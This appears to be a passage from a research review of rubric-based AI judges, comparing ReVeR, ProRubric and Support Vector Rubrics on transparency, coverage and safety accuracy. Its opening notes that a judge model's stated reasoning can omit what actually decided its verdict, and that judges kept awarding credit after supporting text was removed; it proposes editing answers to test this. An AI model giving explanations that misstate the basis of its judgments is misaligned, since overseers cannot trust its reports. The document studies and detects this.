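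In ReVeR's training, the larger model wrote its reasoning before anyone compared its verdict with the label, which removes one incentive to invent reasons. That reasoning could still leave out what decided the verdict.

The best way to find what caused a judge's verdict is to change the answer and see whether the verdict changes. The judge's explanation suggests what to change. If the stated reason for a pass is that the answer contains 16 p's, a developer can remove two and run the judge again. If the reason is that the answer warned about an interaction, the developer can delete the warning. This test is worth running because judges in Fan and Yoon's experiment often kept giving credit after the supporting text was removed.

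### Where transparency has a cost

Part of the apparent trade-off comes from output formats. A single overall rating hides the marks for individual criteria, and in medicine, policies trained with it did better than those trained with a weighted sum. But ProRubric did equally well while showing a verdict for each group of criteria, so the better result didn't require hiding everything. Using programs to test letter counts and word limits makes those verdicts easier to check and more accurate.

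The loss of expert-like criteria in ReVeR also seems to come from the particular design of its reward, which was given for separating two answers but not for covering the task. Liu and Wang could add a reward for covering what experts ask for, though they did not test whether this would preserve the gain in accuracy.

Catch-all criteria raise a harder conflict, between covering a lot and being easy to check, and none of these systems avoids it. "Written entirely in Spanish" leaves almost nothing for the judge to decide but covers only one requirement, while "useful and accurate" covers many requirements but leaves much to the judge.

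Readable criteria lowered accuracy on one benchmark's safety questions and raised it on another's. On RewardBench 2, Support Vector Rubrics scored 72.4% on safety, compared with 83.3% for the same judge without a rubric and 96.7% for Skywork, which had dedicated safety data. On RubricBench, human rubrics raised that judge's safety accuracy from 60.0% to 92.5%, while Support Vector Rubrics reached 83.8%. The judge could therefore apply written safety criteria well when people had written the right ones.
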